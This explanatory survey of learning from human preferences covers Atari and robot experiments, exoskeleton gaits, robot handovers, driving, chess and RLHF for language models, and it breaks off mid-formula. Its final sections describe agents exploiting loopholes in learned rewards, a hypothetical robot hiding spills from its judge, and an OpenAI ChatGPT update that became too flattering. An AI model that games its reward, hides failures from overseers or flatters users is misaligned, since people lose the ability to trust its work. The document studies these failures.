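
The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues kept the idea of fitting a reward and replaced the hand-made descriptions with neural networks. One network chooses actions and others estimate rewards, from raw images in the Atari games. Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the learned reward.
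- The system cuts the resulting runs into clips of one to two seconds and sends some pairs to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
- The reward networks train on the answers, using the likelihood described in the previous section.

The loop begins with comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, which made up a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks. Comparisons then become less frequent, falling to half the initial rate after two million steps. They continue throughout training because a better policy reaches situations that earlier clips didn't show. In the Atari games, the reward networks train only on the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones carry enough weight.

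To choose the pairs, the system trains three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the networks' predictions differ most. Suppose the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer clip A to clip B. Any answer will contradict at least one of these predictions. If all three give 0.5 for another pair, the person may find those clips equally good, and the system skips the pair.

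To keep information about the true reward from the agent, the researchers blacked out the score in the Atari games. They also removed the signal that a run had ended, since ending a run when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

#### Robots and Atari games

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all with a known reward. The researchers trained some agents on answers from people and others on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Neither group saw the reward itself. A third group trained directly on it.

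In the robot tasks, training on 700 answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from the program, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. People's answers were 50–100% as useful as the program's in all but one task. In that task, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which guided learning better than the program's answers.

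The Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 answers per game, and the results varied:

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or nearly matched it with 3,300 answers from the program |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came close with the program's answers, but more slowly; with people's answers, the agent never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot with the program's answers but never matched it |
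| Enduro | Beat it with people's answers |

In most games, people's answers were about as useful as the program's or slightly worse, and often did about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it seldom earns a reward, but people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead. In Qbert, the short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

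An answer usually took three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. Partly because the clips were short, the loop used less than ten times as much human time as the earlier methods of Akrour and colleagues, despite using about a hundred times as many comparisons. The 5,500 pairs for an Atari game contain about 275,000 steps of play, roughly 0.5% of the 50 million steps on which the agent trained. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation, so asking for fewer answers would have saved little money.

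These results are less reliable for human answers than for the program's. Each curve for human answers comes from a single training run, whereas the others average three or five. In two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers. Contractors answered for the other tasks, following written instructions. For a one-legged robot, for example, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The benchmark experiments therefore show that people can communicate a known goal through comparisons, but not that the method can learn what people want when nobody has written it down.

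Three other tasks come closer to that. The researchers taught the one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers in less than an hour, and a two-legged one to run on one leg with 800. They used about 1,300 answers to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars. None of these tasks has an obvious reward function, so the evidence is videos, and the researchers themselves were the judges.

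#### Removing parts of the loop

Christiano and colleagues then removed one part of the loop at a time, using answers from the program. Performance suffered most visibly when they collected all the answers at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward networks had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. This problem matters for any agent that strongly optimises a learned reward.

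Replacing clips with single frames also hurt performance in the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested reward networks trained on the clips' true total rewards instead of comparisons. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

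### Choosing better questions

The benefit of choosing questions carefully depends on the task. Wilson and colleagues tested two methods for choosing them. In *query by disagreement*, the algorithm draws two likely policies and asks about their clips only if the clips differ enough. In *expected belief change*, it considers many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution over policies the most.

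In the valley task, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many of the random policies behaved almost identically, so random questions often showed clips that were hard to tell apart. In the bicycle task, the two methods differed little because the clips started near balance, where good and bad riding are easy to distinguish. A task in which a jointed robot swings up into a handstand needed only about 25 random questions, which left little room for improvement. Expected belief change was usually slightly better than query by disagreement, but took about ten times as much computation.

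A question can be informative and still be useless for finding a good policy. If the robot already knows that two routes are poor, learning which is worse doesn't help. The criterion in *APRIL*, called the *expected utility of selection*, takes this into account. For a new run $u$ and the best run so far $u^*$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(\langle w,u\rangle,\langle w,u^*\rangle)\big],$$

the return expected from whichever of the two the person turns out to prefer, averaged over all the weights $w$ that fit the answers so far.

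Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the best run so far has a return of 5 under both. Run A would have a return of 6 under both, so asking about it has an expected utility of 6. Run B would have a return of 10 under one and 0 under the other. The robot can keep its old run if B turns out worse, so asking about B has an expected utility of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, even though B's average return is only 5. Since 7.5 is higher than 6, the robot should demonstrate B.

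Akrour and colleagues could only approximate this criterion. They tested the approximation on an artificial ranking problem with 10 to 100 dimensions. The approximation chose good questions, but as the number of dimensions grew, random questions became equally good.

Disagreement between neural networks is an even cruder guide to which questions to ask. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing questions at random, but they don't explain why. One possibility is that the networks disagree most about strange clips that people also find hard to judge, or that a good policy would never produce.

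The timing of questions also matters. An algorithm that fully optimises its policy before every question needs few answers, but early on it wastes many runs optimising a reward that is still mostly wrong. Christiano and colleagues, like several others, therefore ask each question after only a little training. This makes sense when runs are hard to collect, as on a real robot. In a fast simulator, where answers are harder to get than runs, more training between questions may be better.

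Knowing how a person makes mistakes could further reduce the number of answers needed. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the pattern of mistakes instead of assuming the standard choice model. This is consistent with *Programming by Feedback*, which found that a wrong estimate of the user's reliability slows learning.

### Reusing old experience

The agent needs many runs as well as answers. Christiano and colleagues used algorithms that learn from recent runs and then discard them. These algorithms need more runs, but they work well when the reward keeps changing. Other algorithms need fewer runs because they store every step, as a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and learn from it many times. In PbRL the stored reward soon goes out of date, because the reward network changes with every batch of answers.

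*PEBBLE* (2021) addresses this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward network changes. Suppose the cup robot once walked quickly from the middle of the room to the table, and the network gave this a reward of 2. After more comparisons, the network gives it −1. The algorithm replaces the old reward and keeps the rest of the record, because the new reward doesn't change what the robot did or what happened as a result. Nobody has to answer another question, and the robot doesn't have to repeat the walk.

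The agent also trains for a while before anyone gives feedback, and during this period it is encouraged to visit as many different states as possible. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so comparing two clips of it provides little information about what the person prefers. After this training, even the first questions show different kinds of behaviour. In the experiments, recalculating the stored rewards greatly reduced the number of runs and answers needed.

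### Training a policy without a reward model

Fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it means solving two learning problems, and the second is slow and often unstable. If only a policy is needed, fitting it directly to people's comparisons would be simpler. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by assuming that people judge clips by regret instead of summed reward.

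The method relies on a version of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random. The strength of this bonus is $\alpha$. In this version, the best policy and the optimal advantage, which is the negative of regret for a single step, determine each other:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

An action that the best policy chooses often has an advantage near 0, and one that it almost never chooses has a large negative advantage. Putting this into the logistic choice model gives

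$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\Big(-\alpha\big[\sum_{\tau_1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{\tau_2}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]\Big)}.$$

The only unknown left is the policy. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the robot walks slowly with probability 0.8 and quickly with probability 0.2, both at the door and in the middle of the room. The formula predicts that people prefer a slow stretch to a quick one from the same state with probability 0.8. For a run of two slow stretches against a run of two quick ones, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. If people prefer the slow run more often than that, training raises the policy's probability of walking slowly.

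Like the earlier method of Wilson and colleagues, contrastive preference learning scores a clip by how well it agrees with a candidate policy. But it measures agreement by the probability of the clip's actions under that policy, so it needs no distance between runs. It also doesn't need a simulator, because it can train on a fixed set of clips. Direct preference optimisation, a method for language models from the same year, removes the separate reward model by a similar substitution.

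Without a reward, the agent can't practise in the environment and score its own attempts, so it learns only about the actions and states in the clips, plus whatever the network generalises from them. As in the example of the cup with a lid, the learned policy also applies only to the environment in which people gave their answers.

The method also depends on people judging by regret. SP3O's choice model, in which people extrapolate from the agent's current behaviour, requires less of them. But the meaning of an answer then depends on the policy that produced the clips, so it's important to know that policy.

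### When a model answers the questions

A vision-language model can replace the person in any of these methods. RL-VLM-F, a system from 2024, gives such a model two images from an agent's runs and a written description of the goal, has it choose the image closer to the goal, and fits a reward to the choices. The rest of the loop stays the same. Collecting a few thousand comparisons no longer takes hours of a person's time and can be done at any time of day.

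The learned reward then depends on how the model interprets a sentence. If the sentence is "carry the cup to the table", the model may or may not rank a clip lower for a spill on the carpet, and no person watches the clips to notice that the sentence didn't mention spills. This removes one of the main reasons for using comparisons, which is that people can recognise a problem they didn't think to mention. Another reason remains, which is that nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a spill.

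Collecting more answers averages out people's occasional errors, such as pressing the wrong button. But a model that can't detect a few drops of water on a pale carpet will make the same mistake every time, so more of its answers will only reinforce the error in the learned reward. Which pairs a model gets wrong can matter more than how many, as in the pole-balancing experiment by Li, Kethireddy and Das. A larger model that makes fewer mistakes could therefore do more harm if those mistakes all favoured the same bad behaviour.

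But for much of the research, the change is smaller than it seems. Programs made the comparisons in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues, in *APRIL*, and in the simulated cancer treatments. The contractors in the 2017 experiments followed written instructions, much as a vision-language model does. In all these cases, someone had already decided what counted as better, and the experiments tested whether an algorithm could recover that decision from comparisons.

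A model's answers may be a good substitute for human judgments when the goal is easy to state and see, such as a closed drawer or a raised hand. If the aim is to find out what people care about, those answers are at best a prediction of human preferences. Researchers can test that prediction by having people judge a sample of the same pairs, including clips from late in training, when the agent has had time to find behaviour that the model rates too highly.

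## Where preference-based learning has worked

Researchers have trained physical machines from human comparisons mostly when a few parameters determine the machine's behaviour. An exoskeleton's gait, for example, depends on step length, step duration and a few other settings, and the wearer can feel which of two gaits is more comfortable. Tasks that need a neural network require many more comparisons, and researchers have usually had a program supply them. Language models are the main exception, because their developers could pay for tens of thousands of human judgements.

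### Exoskeletons and spinal stimulation

Atalante, made by Wandercraft, is a motorised frame for the legs that lets people who otherwise can't walk do so without crutches. Engineers can compute many stable gaits for it in advance, but no standard measure predicts which gait a user will find comfortable. Even the energy the user burns doesn't predict this, because the motors do the work.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019), three able-bodied people compared gaits. A program called CoSpar chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After each short walk, the user said whether she liked it more or less than the one before, and she could ask for longer or shorter steps. Users had trouble remembering more than two walks, so each comparison covered only the two most recent.

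CoSpar keeps a probability distribution over the user's hidden score for every gait and assumes that similar gaits have similar scores. Before each walk, it draws one complete set of scores at random from this distribution and tries the gait with the highest score, a method called Thompson sampling. If only two gaits are left, and the user's answers so far make it 80% likely that the one with longer steps is better, CoSpar tries that gait 80% of the time. As further answers favor the longer steps, it tries the other gait less often.

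After 20 walks, each user tried three gaits that CoSpar had scored high, middling and low, and ranked them without knowing the scores. All three users' rankings matched CoSpar's. One user repeated the procedure with two settings at a time, and the rankings matched again.

Comfort depends on more than two settings. Six settings with ten possible values each give a million gaits, and CoSpar would have to update the score of every one after each answer. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* by considering only a few gaits at a time: those the user had already tried or suggested, and those along a random line through her current favourite.

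Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each took 30 walks in one. Each gave at most 29 comparisons, plus suggestions, in about an hour. Without telling them, the researchers then tested each person's predicted best gait against four random ones. Four users preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. In total, users preferred the predicted gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, compared with the 12 expected by chance.

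The users didn't know they were taking a test, which makes the result more trustworthy, but a random gait is easier to beat than one chosen by an experienced technician would have been. None of the users was paralysed, and the researchers expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences.

No single formula for comfort would have fitted every user in the same experiment. Most users' choices fitted a formula that rewards dynamic walking, in which the body tips forward into each step, but one user's fitted the opposite formula, which rewards keeping the body's weight over the feet.

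Later systems use even fewer comparisons. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a hip exoskeleton that learns from 12 comparisons. The researchers chose that number after a pilot study so that users wouldn't tire or forget what they were comparing. After a rest, users compared their preferred assistance with altered versions in random order. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also fits a statistical model to one user at a time, because training a larger model on many people's answers makes collecting data expensive.

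Comparisons of gaits can come from an observer instead of the person walking. *POLAR* (2022) reports that preference-based learning found stable, natural-looking gaits for a two-legged robot and a powered prosthesis. The observer only had to pick the better of two gaits, whereas engineers usually tune them by hand, which takes a lot of guessing about how each setting affects the walk.

Comparisons have also guided the treatment of patients. In 2017, Sui, Yue and Burdick tested a dueling bandit algorithm in a clinical trial of spinal cord stimulation, in which electrodes send current to an injured spinal cord. There were too many electrode settings to try them all, so the algorithm used the similarity between settings to generalize from noisy comparisons of a few.

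All these problems are closer to dueling bandits than to full PbRL. The program chooses settings, and a conventional controller turns them into movement. There is no credit assignment problem, because each comparison applies directly to the settings rather than to a long series of actions. This is a major reason a dozen answers can be enough.

### Robot arms

A robot handing someone a bottle has to time its release well, because the bottle falls if it lets go too early and the person has to tug if it lets go too late. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) had a real robot arm with a three-fingered hand pass a 1.5-litre bottle to people who approached at different speeds. Seven numbers controlled the handover, including the arm's stiffness in several directions and how firmly the fingers held on as the person pulled.

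After each handover, the person either scored it from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than the previous one. People mostly gave scores to very good or very bad handovers. The algorithm fitted a reward to both kinds of answer, then used that reward to evaluate many settings the robot had never tried. It updated the policy after the first 40 handovers, then after every ten more. The policy set the seven numbers according to the speed of the person's hand.

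Over five repetitions of the whole experiment, the average estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. The robot learned to let the bottle turn more easily with the person's hand and to keep its grip until the person carried about 80% of the bottle's weight, instead of half. When the person moved fast, the arm gave way more vertically, which reduced the force on their hand. The transfer took about half a second in good handovers, whereas the robot typically held on for one or two seconds in those that people disliked.

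These changes make sense, but the figures of 6.8 and 8 come from a reward fitted to the same people's answers. A stronger test would have been to ask new people to compare the hand-tuned starting policy with the final one, without telling them which was which. Wirth and colleagues also note that the number of comparisons and the distance from the best possible policy are unclear. Kupcsik and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, since they involved one object and few people.

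Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran user studies of a finished system in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*. They trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people, then improved it with preference learning. Receivers found it more comfortable than a robot that holds the object still, and the handovers were faster. However, a robot that follows the receiver's movements might beat a motionless one even without preference learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much preference learning helped.

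#### Carrying knives, eggs and water

A robot carrying a knife past a shopper can take many paths that avoid a collision, but most would alarm the shopper. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) let people correct such paths on two real robots, Baxter at a grocery checkout and PR2 in a household. The robot proposes a few paths in a simulator, and the user clicks on one that is better than the robot's first choice. The user can also correct a single point on a path by pushing Baxter's arm or, for PR2, dragging a marker on a screen.

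Each correction is a comparison, because it means that the improved path $\bar y$ is better than the proposed path $y$. The algorithm describes a path in situation $x$ by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as distances to nearby objects, and scores it by a weighted sum with weights $w$. After each correction, it updates the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w+\phi(x,\bar y)-\phi(x,y).$$

If the new path keeps the knife further from the shopper and is otherwise the same, only the weight on that distance changes, and the robot will keep knives further away next time. The user only has to show a slightly better path, not the best one, which helps because demonstrating a complete motion with a seven-jointed arm is difficult.

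Five students each taught the Baxter robot ten tasks. On average, they needed about three clicks and two pushes per task, and took 5.5 minutes. They rated their own results between 3.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. Two more people trained the PR2 robot, with similar ratings.

Jain and colleagues also compared their algorithm with a planner that followed hand-written rules, such as keeping a glass upright. For this test, experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the algorithm's top-ranked path averaged 89% of the highest available rating in the grocery tasks and 85% in the household tasks. The rule-based planner averaged 57% and 44%. Some preferences are hard to write as rules, for instance that heavy objects shouldn't pass over fragile ones.

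Wirth and colleagues describe this set-up as simulated, but it used real robots and simulated only the proposed paths. Its main limit is that the researchers designed the features by hand and a planner could already work out how to move the arm, so users only had to teach the robot which movements were preferable.

### Neural networks and the 500-answer problem

Neural networks can learn without hand-designed features, but they need many more answers. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) says that current deep methods need 500 or more, orders of magnitude more than earlier methods, and calls this unrealistic. He also objects that most of the research uses simulated users, although little is known about how closely they resemble real ones. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, several people shared the answering, which is inappropriate if an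 agent is meant to suit one person.

Whether 500 answers is too many depends on what the person has to do for each one. Comparing a pair of short clips takes three to five seconds, so 500 answers take about half an hour. The exoskeleton users managed about 36 walks in an hour, so at their pace 500 comparisons would take roughly 14 hours of walking.

In Akrour's own project, a program decides when to plant crops and how much to water and fertilise them, in a simulator based on a crop-growth model that has been in use for more than 30 years. Farmers would have to weigh yield against other aims, and comparing two growing seasons takes more thought than comparing two clips of a walking robot. Akrour thinks 500 answers are probably too many for this task.

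One way to ask people for fewer comparisons is to reuse their answers from earlier tasks. In their *PrefO2O* experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 100 human answers for each of several simulated robot tasks and none for the new task the robot had to learn. A network learned to represent the difference between two runs in a way that depends as little as possible on the task. For example, a preference for the run in which the arm moves more directly toward a window handle should be represented much like a preference for the run in which it moves more directly toward a cube. In the new task, the algorithm matches pairs of runs with similar old pairs and copies their answers, giving less weight to doubtful matches.

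After training in simulation, the policies controlled a real robot arm. They stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and picked up an object and placed it in a container in 6 of 10. Policies from PEARL, an earlier method for transferring preferences, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at stacking and 1 of 10 at picking and placing.

With only ten attempts per task, the success rates are rough estimates, but the advantage over PEARL appears in both tasks. This suggests that a few hundred human answers can be useful beyond the tasks people gave them for. The experiment provides less evidence about what people want from the new task, because nobody judged runs of that task. A designer could also have written a reward for the new task, since a program can easily check whether one cube is on top of another.

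### Driving

Passengers differ in how they want a car to drive, and they may not want it to drive the way they do. In a 2017 simulator study by Basu and colleagues, people preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, though many believed that the cautious style was their own. Asking them to compare driving styles could reveal this preference, whereas learning from their demonstrations would have taught the car the wrong style.

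Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a method for such comparisons in the same year, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. It represents a driver's preferences as weights on a few features, such as speed and the distance to other cars. The program computes two new manoeuvres, rather than picking two clips from a collection, and designs them so that either answer will rule out as many of the remaining candidate weights as possible. A pair that splits the candidates 50 to 50 is better than one that splits them 90 to 10, because either answer is certain to remove half.

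With simulated answers, this method learned the weights faster than choosing questions at random. Sadigh and colleagues also tested it with real people in a simple driving simulator. Novoseller and colleagues count this work among the successful applications of PbRL, which is fair for learning driving preferences. But the participants judged short manoeuvres on a screen, so they felt no acceleration and faced no risk.

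### Chess and Othello

For decades, chess players have recorded preferences in their game annotations, though not to train machines. Wirth and Fürnkranz turned the symbols that annotators attach to moves and positions into comparisons, and used them to learn a function that scores positions. Their program then chose the move that led to the highest-scoring position.

Its play approached that of a program with a near-optimal hand-written scoring function. But the best results took 2.12 million comparisons to set the weights of only 15 preselected features. Using so many comparisons was practical only because the annotations already existed. Wirth and colleagues suggest using such data to train a first version of a policy, then improving that policy by other means.

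A chess program can learn without preferences, because winning is an exact measure of success. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned from the results of games against itself to play far better than any person. The chess experiment is valuable because it tested noisy judgements by real experts in a domain where researchers can measure the result.

Runarsson and Lucas inferred preferences from the moves that Othello players chose, assuming that each was better than the alternatives. Nobody explicitly compared moves, so this is closer to inverse reinforcement learning.

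### Medicine

Medical experiments have mostly used simulated patients and simulated preferences, as Cheng and colleagues did for cancer. In simulations of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a program likewise ranks treatments by stated goals such as survival. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what doctors or patients prefer.

Xu and colleagues list clinical trials among the areas where PbRL "has been widely applied" and cite a 2011 lung cancer study by Zhao and colleagues, but that study didn't use preferences. Zhao and colleagues designed a trial in which an algorithm learns which drugs to give as first and second treatments and when to begin the second. They used Q-learning, a standard method that learns from numerical rewards, with the patient's survival time as the reward. They tested the design on simulated patients.

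Wirth and colleagues also cite the 2011 study, but correctly, as an example of ordinary reinforcement learning in medicine. For clinical trials, Novoseller and colleagues cite work by Sui and colleagues, whose research on spinal stimulation is a much better example. It involved real patients and comparisons, although choosing a stimulation setting is simpler than planning months of treatment.

### Language models

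Text suits comparisons well because two answers to the same prompt begin from the same state, and a person can usually read both in a minute or two. It is also hard to write a numerical reward for a good summary or a helpful reply.

#### Summaries and InstructGPT

In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. Contractors compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The researchers fitted a reward function to their choices and trained a language model to maximise it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

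In separate comparisons, people then judged the trained model's summaries against those the posts' writers had written themselves. They preferred the summary by a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Stiennon and colleagues had trained and monitored the contractors closely, and the contractors agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

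InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented in 2022, extended the method from summaries to requests of almost any kind. Some of the project's contractors, who numbered about 40, wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Others ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The rest of the process was much the same as for summaries.

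Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and still did so 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

Some of this gain came from imitation, because a model trained only on the example answers also beat GPT-3, though by less. To check that the model hadn't just learned its trainers' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors who had supplied no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the trainers did. But contractors who follow a company's instructions aren't a sample of the people who use a model. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so even this group didn't share one set of preferences.

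These experiments are the strongest evidence that learning from human preferences works at large scale. The judges were real people, the tasks had no obvious reward function, and the final test was whether people preferred the results. OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT in late 2022 with nearly the same method.

#### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

Developers now train language models on a combination of preferences and other kinds of feedback. For mathematics and code, they mainly use rewards based on whether a program finds the answer correct. Preferences remain useful for tone, helpfulness and open-ended writing, but they often come from another model instead of people.

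According to DeepSeek's published account of its reasoning model R1 (2025), most of the model's reinforcement learning used checkable answers. The final stage used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the developers had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared answers for helpfulness in place of human judges. It judged each pair several times in different orders, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference.

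Other developers have found different substitutes for human judges:

- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) compares its own answers in pairs, using written criteria.
- For Olmo 3 (2025), the research institute Ai2 did without a judge. It treated an answer from a large model as better than one from a much smaller model.
- Anthropic stated in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, a document describing how it should behave, to create training data that includes rankings of possible answers.

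Developers still use human preferences to train language models. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes a reward model, trained on human preference data, that scores answers to requests with no reference answer. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of ChatGPT's main model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Such ratings are plentiful and come from real users, but they record only whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

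The move from human to AI judges makes it harder to measure how much people contribute. A model that compares answers has usually learned from earlier human preferences, so its comparisons still indirectly reflect some human judgement. The developers of the most capable closed models publish too little to show how many new human comparisons they still collect. InstructGPT's results are good evidence for training on human preferences, but they don't show that those preferences shape a 2026 model's behaviour to the same degree.

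### How much depends on real people

The table lists the main applications for which the source and approximate number of judgements are known.

| Application | Who judged | Number of judgements | Real or simulated | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton gait (Tucker and colleagues) | 6 users | Up to 29 comparisons each, plus suggestions | Real | Random gaits |
| Bottle handover (Kupcsik and colleagues) | A few people | Feedback on 40 handovers, then on 10 per update | Real | Hand-tuned starting policy |
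| Carrying objects (Jain and colleagues) | 7 users | About 5 corrections per task | Real arms, with paths shown in a simulator | Hand-written rules, on paths rated by experts |
| Stacking and placing objects (Wang and colleagues) | Students and staff | 100 per earlier task, none for the new one | Trained in simulation, tested on a real arm | An earlier transfer method |
| Chess (Wirth and colleagues) | Expert annotators | 2.12 million comparisons derived from symbols | Real games | Hand-written scoring function |
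| Cancer treatment (Cheng and colleagues) | A program | Ten simulated pairs for each comparison of two doses | Simulated | Constant and random doses |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Contractors | About 65,000 comparisons | Real text | Summaries written by people |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | About 40 contractors | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Real text | GPT-3 |

People supplied the judgements in seven of these eight cases, but the table overstates how often the field uses human judgements because it leaves out ordinary benchmark experiments. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues lists 16 lines of research and describes three practical applications in detail: the handover, the carrying tasks and chess. Nearly all the others used standard test problems, such as balancing a pole, with preferences calculated from a known reward. An algorithm typically needed between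 5 and 40 of these preferences, but that is weak evidence of how many it would need from a person who hesitates, makes mistakes or changes her mind.

The evidence that learning from real human preferences works is strongest for devices with a few adjustable settings and for language models. It is much weaker for a robot that uses a neural network to learn a long, complicated behaviour from one person's answers, which is what many PbRL papers promise. Most of the evidence for that use comes from experiments in which a program with access to the reward answers the comparisons in place of a person.

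Of the eight comparisons in the last column, only those for the carrying tasks and chess tested learned preferences against rules or scores that an expert had written for the same purpose, and the preferences did clearly better in only one of them. None of the eight gave a skilled designer the same number of hours to write and adjust a reward. Human preferences have worked where nobody had a good reward, but these experiments don't establish that they work better than a reward on which someone has spent equal effort.

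## Whether a learned reward can still be exploited

OpenAI and DeepMind, the companies behind the method of Christiano and colleagues, presented it as a step towards safe AI. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) argues that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour, so it would be safer if nobody had to write such a goal. DeepMind (2017) made the same case. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the simulated backflip, and the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one people taught by comparing clips.

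With comparisons, the designer avoids writing a flawed reward by hand. But the agent still maximises a numerical reward, and one fitted to people's answers can also have loopholes.

### How training finds the errors

A learned reward is most reliable for behaviour like that in the clips people compared. Suppose the cup robot can pick the cup up again after setting it down, but in every run people compared, it set the cup down only once. The learned reward gives 10 points for setting the cup down and none for picking it up. The person comparing the runs only wants the cup on the table, and each repetition wastes time she values at one point.

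| Behaviour | Did people compare it? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk slowly and set the cup down | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Hold the cup in both hands and walk quickly, without spilling | No | 8 | 3 |
| Walk slowly and set the cup down five times | No | 2 | 46 |

The learned reward is accurate for the behaviour people compared and wrong for the other two. It is too low for carrying the cup in both hands, so the robot misses an improvement, and too high for setting the cup down repeatedly, so training pushes the robot to do that. Even if a learned reward is too high as often as too low, an agent that maximises it will seek out the behaviour for which it is too high.

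This doesn't always make the agent worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the case in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, behaviour that scores 10 points above average on the learned reward is, on average, only 5 points above average on the true reward. More optimisation therefore still helps. The true return falls only if something else goes wrong, such as errors growing as the policy moves away from the behaviour people compared.

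People's preferences can also be mistaken. Suppose the robot spills some water behind the table, where the person can't see it, and she prefers this run because it was quick. A learned reward that predicts her answer perfectly will then encourage hidden spills. Fitting the answers more closely helps when the learned reward predicts people's preferences wrongly, but not when people prefer something that only looks good.

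### When the learned reward misreads the preferences

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, the judge comparing the clips was a program with access to the game score, so the agent could not mislead it. To test the learned rewards, they froze one from a successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

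Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on learned rewards that had been frozen. These agents didn't play significantly better in any game than agents whose reward was still changing, and they played much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, they found loopholes that raised the learned reward but lowered the game score. When comparisons continued during training, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, but the researchers found no lasting exploitation.

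Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Because human comparisons would have cost too much, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to 90,000 of these judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest reward.

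They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of all answers are unchanged and grows as they change. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward followed

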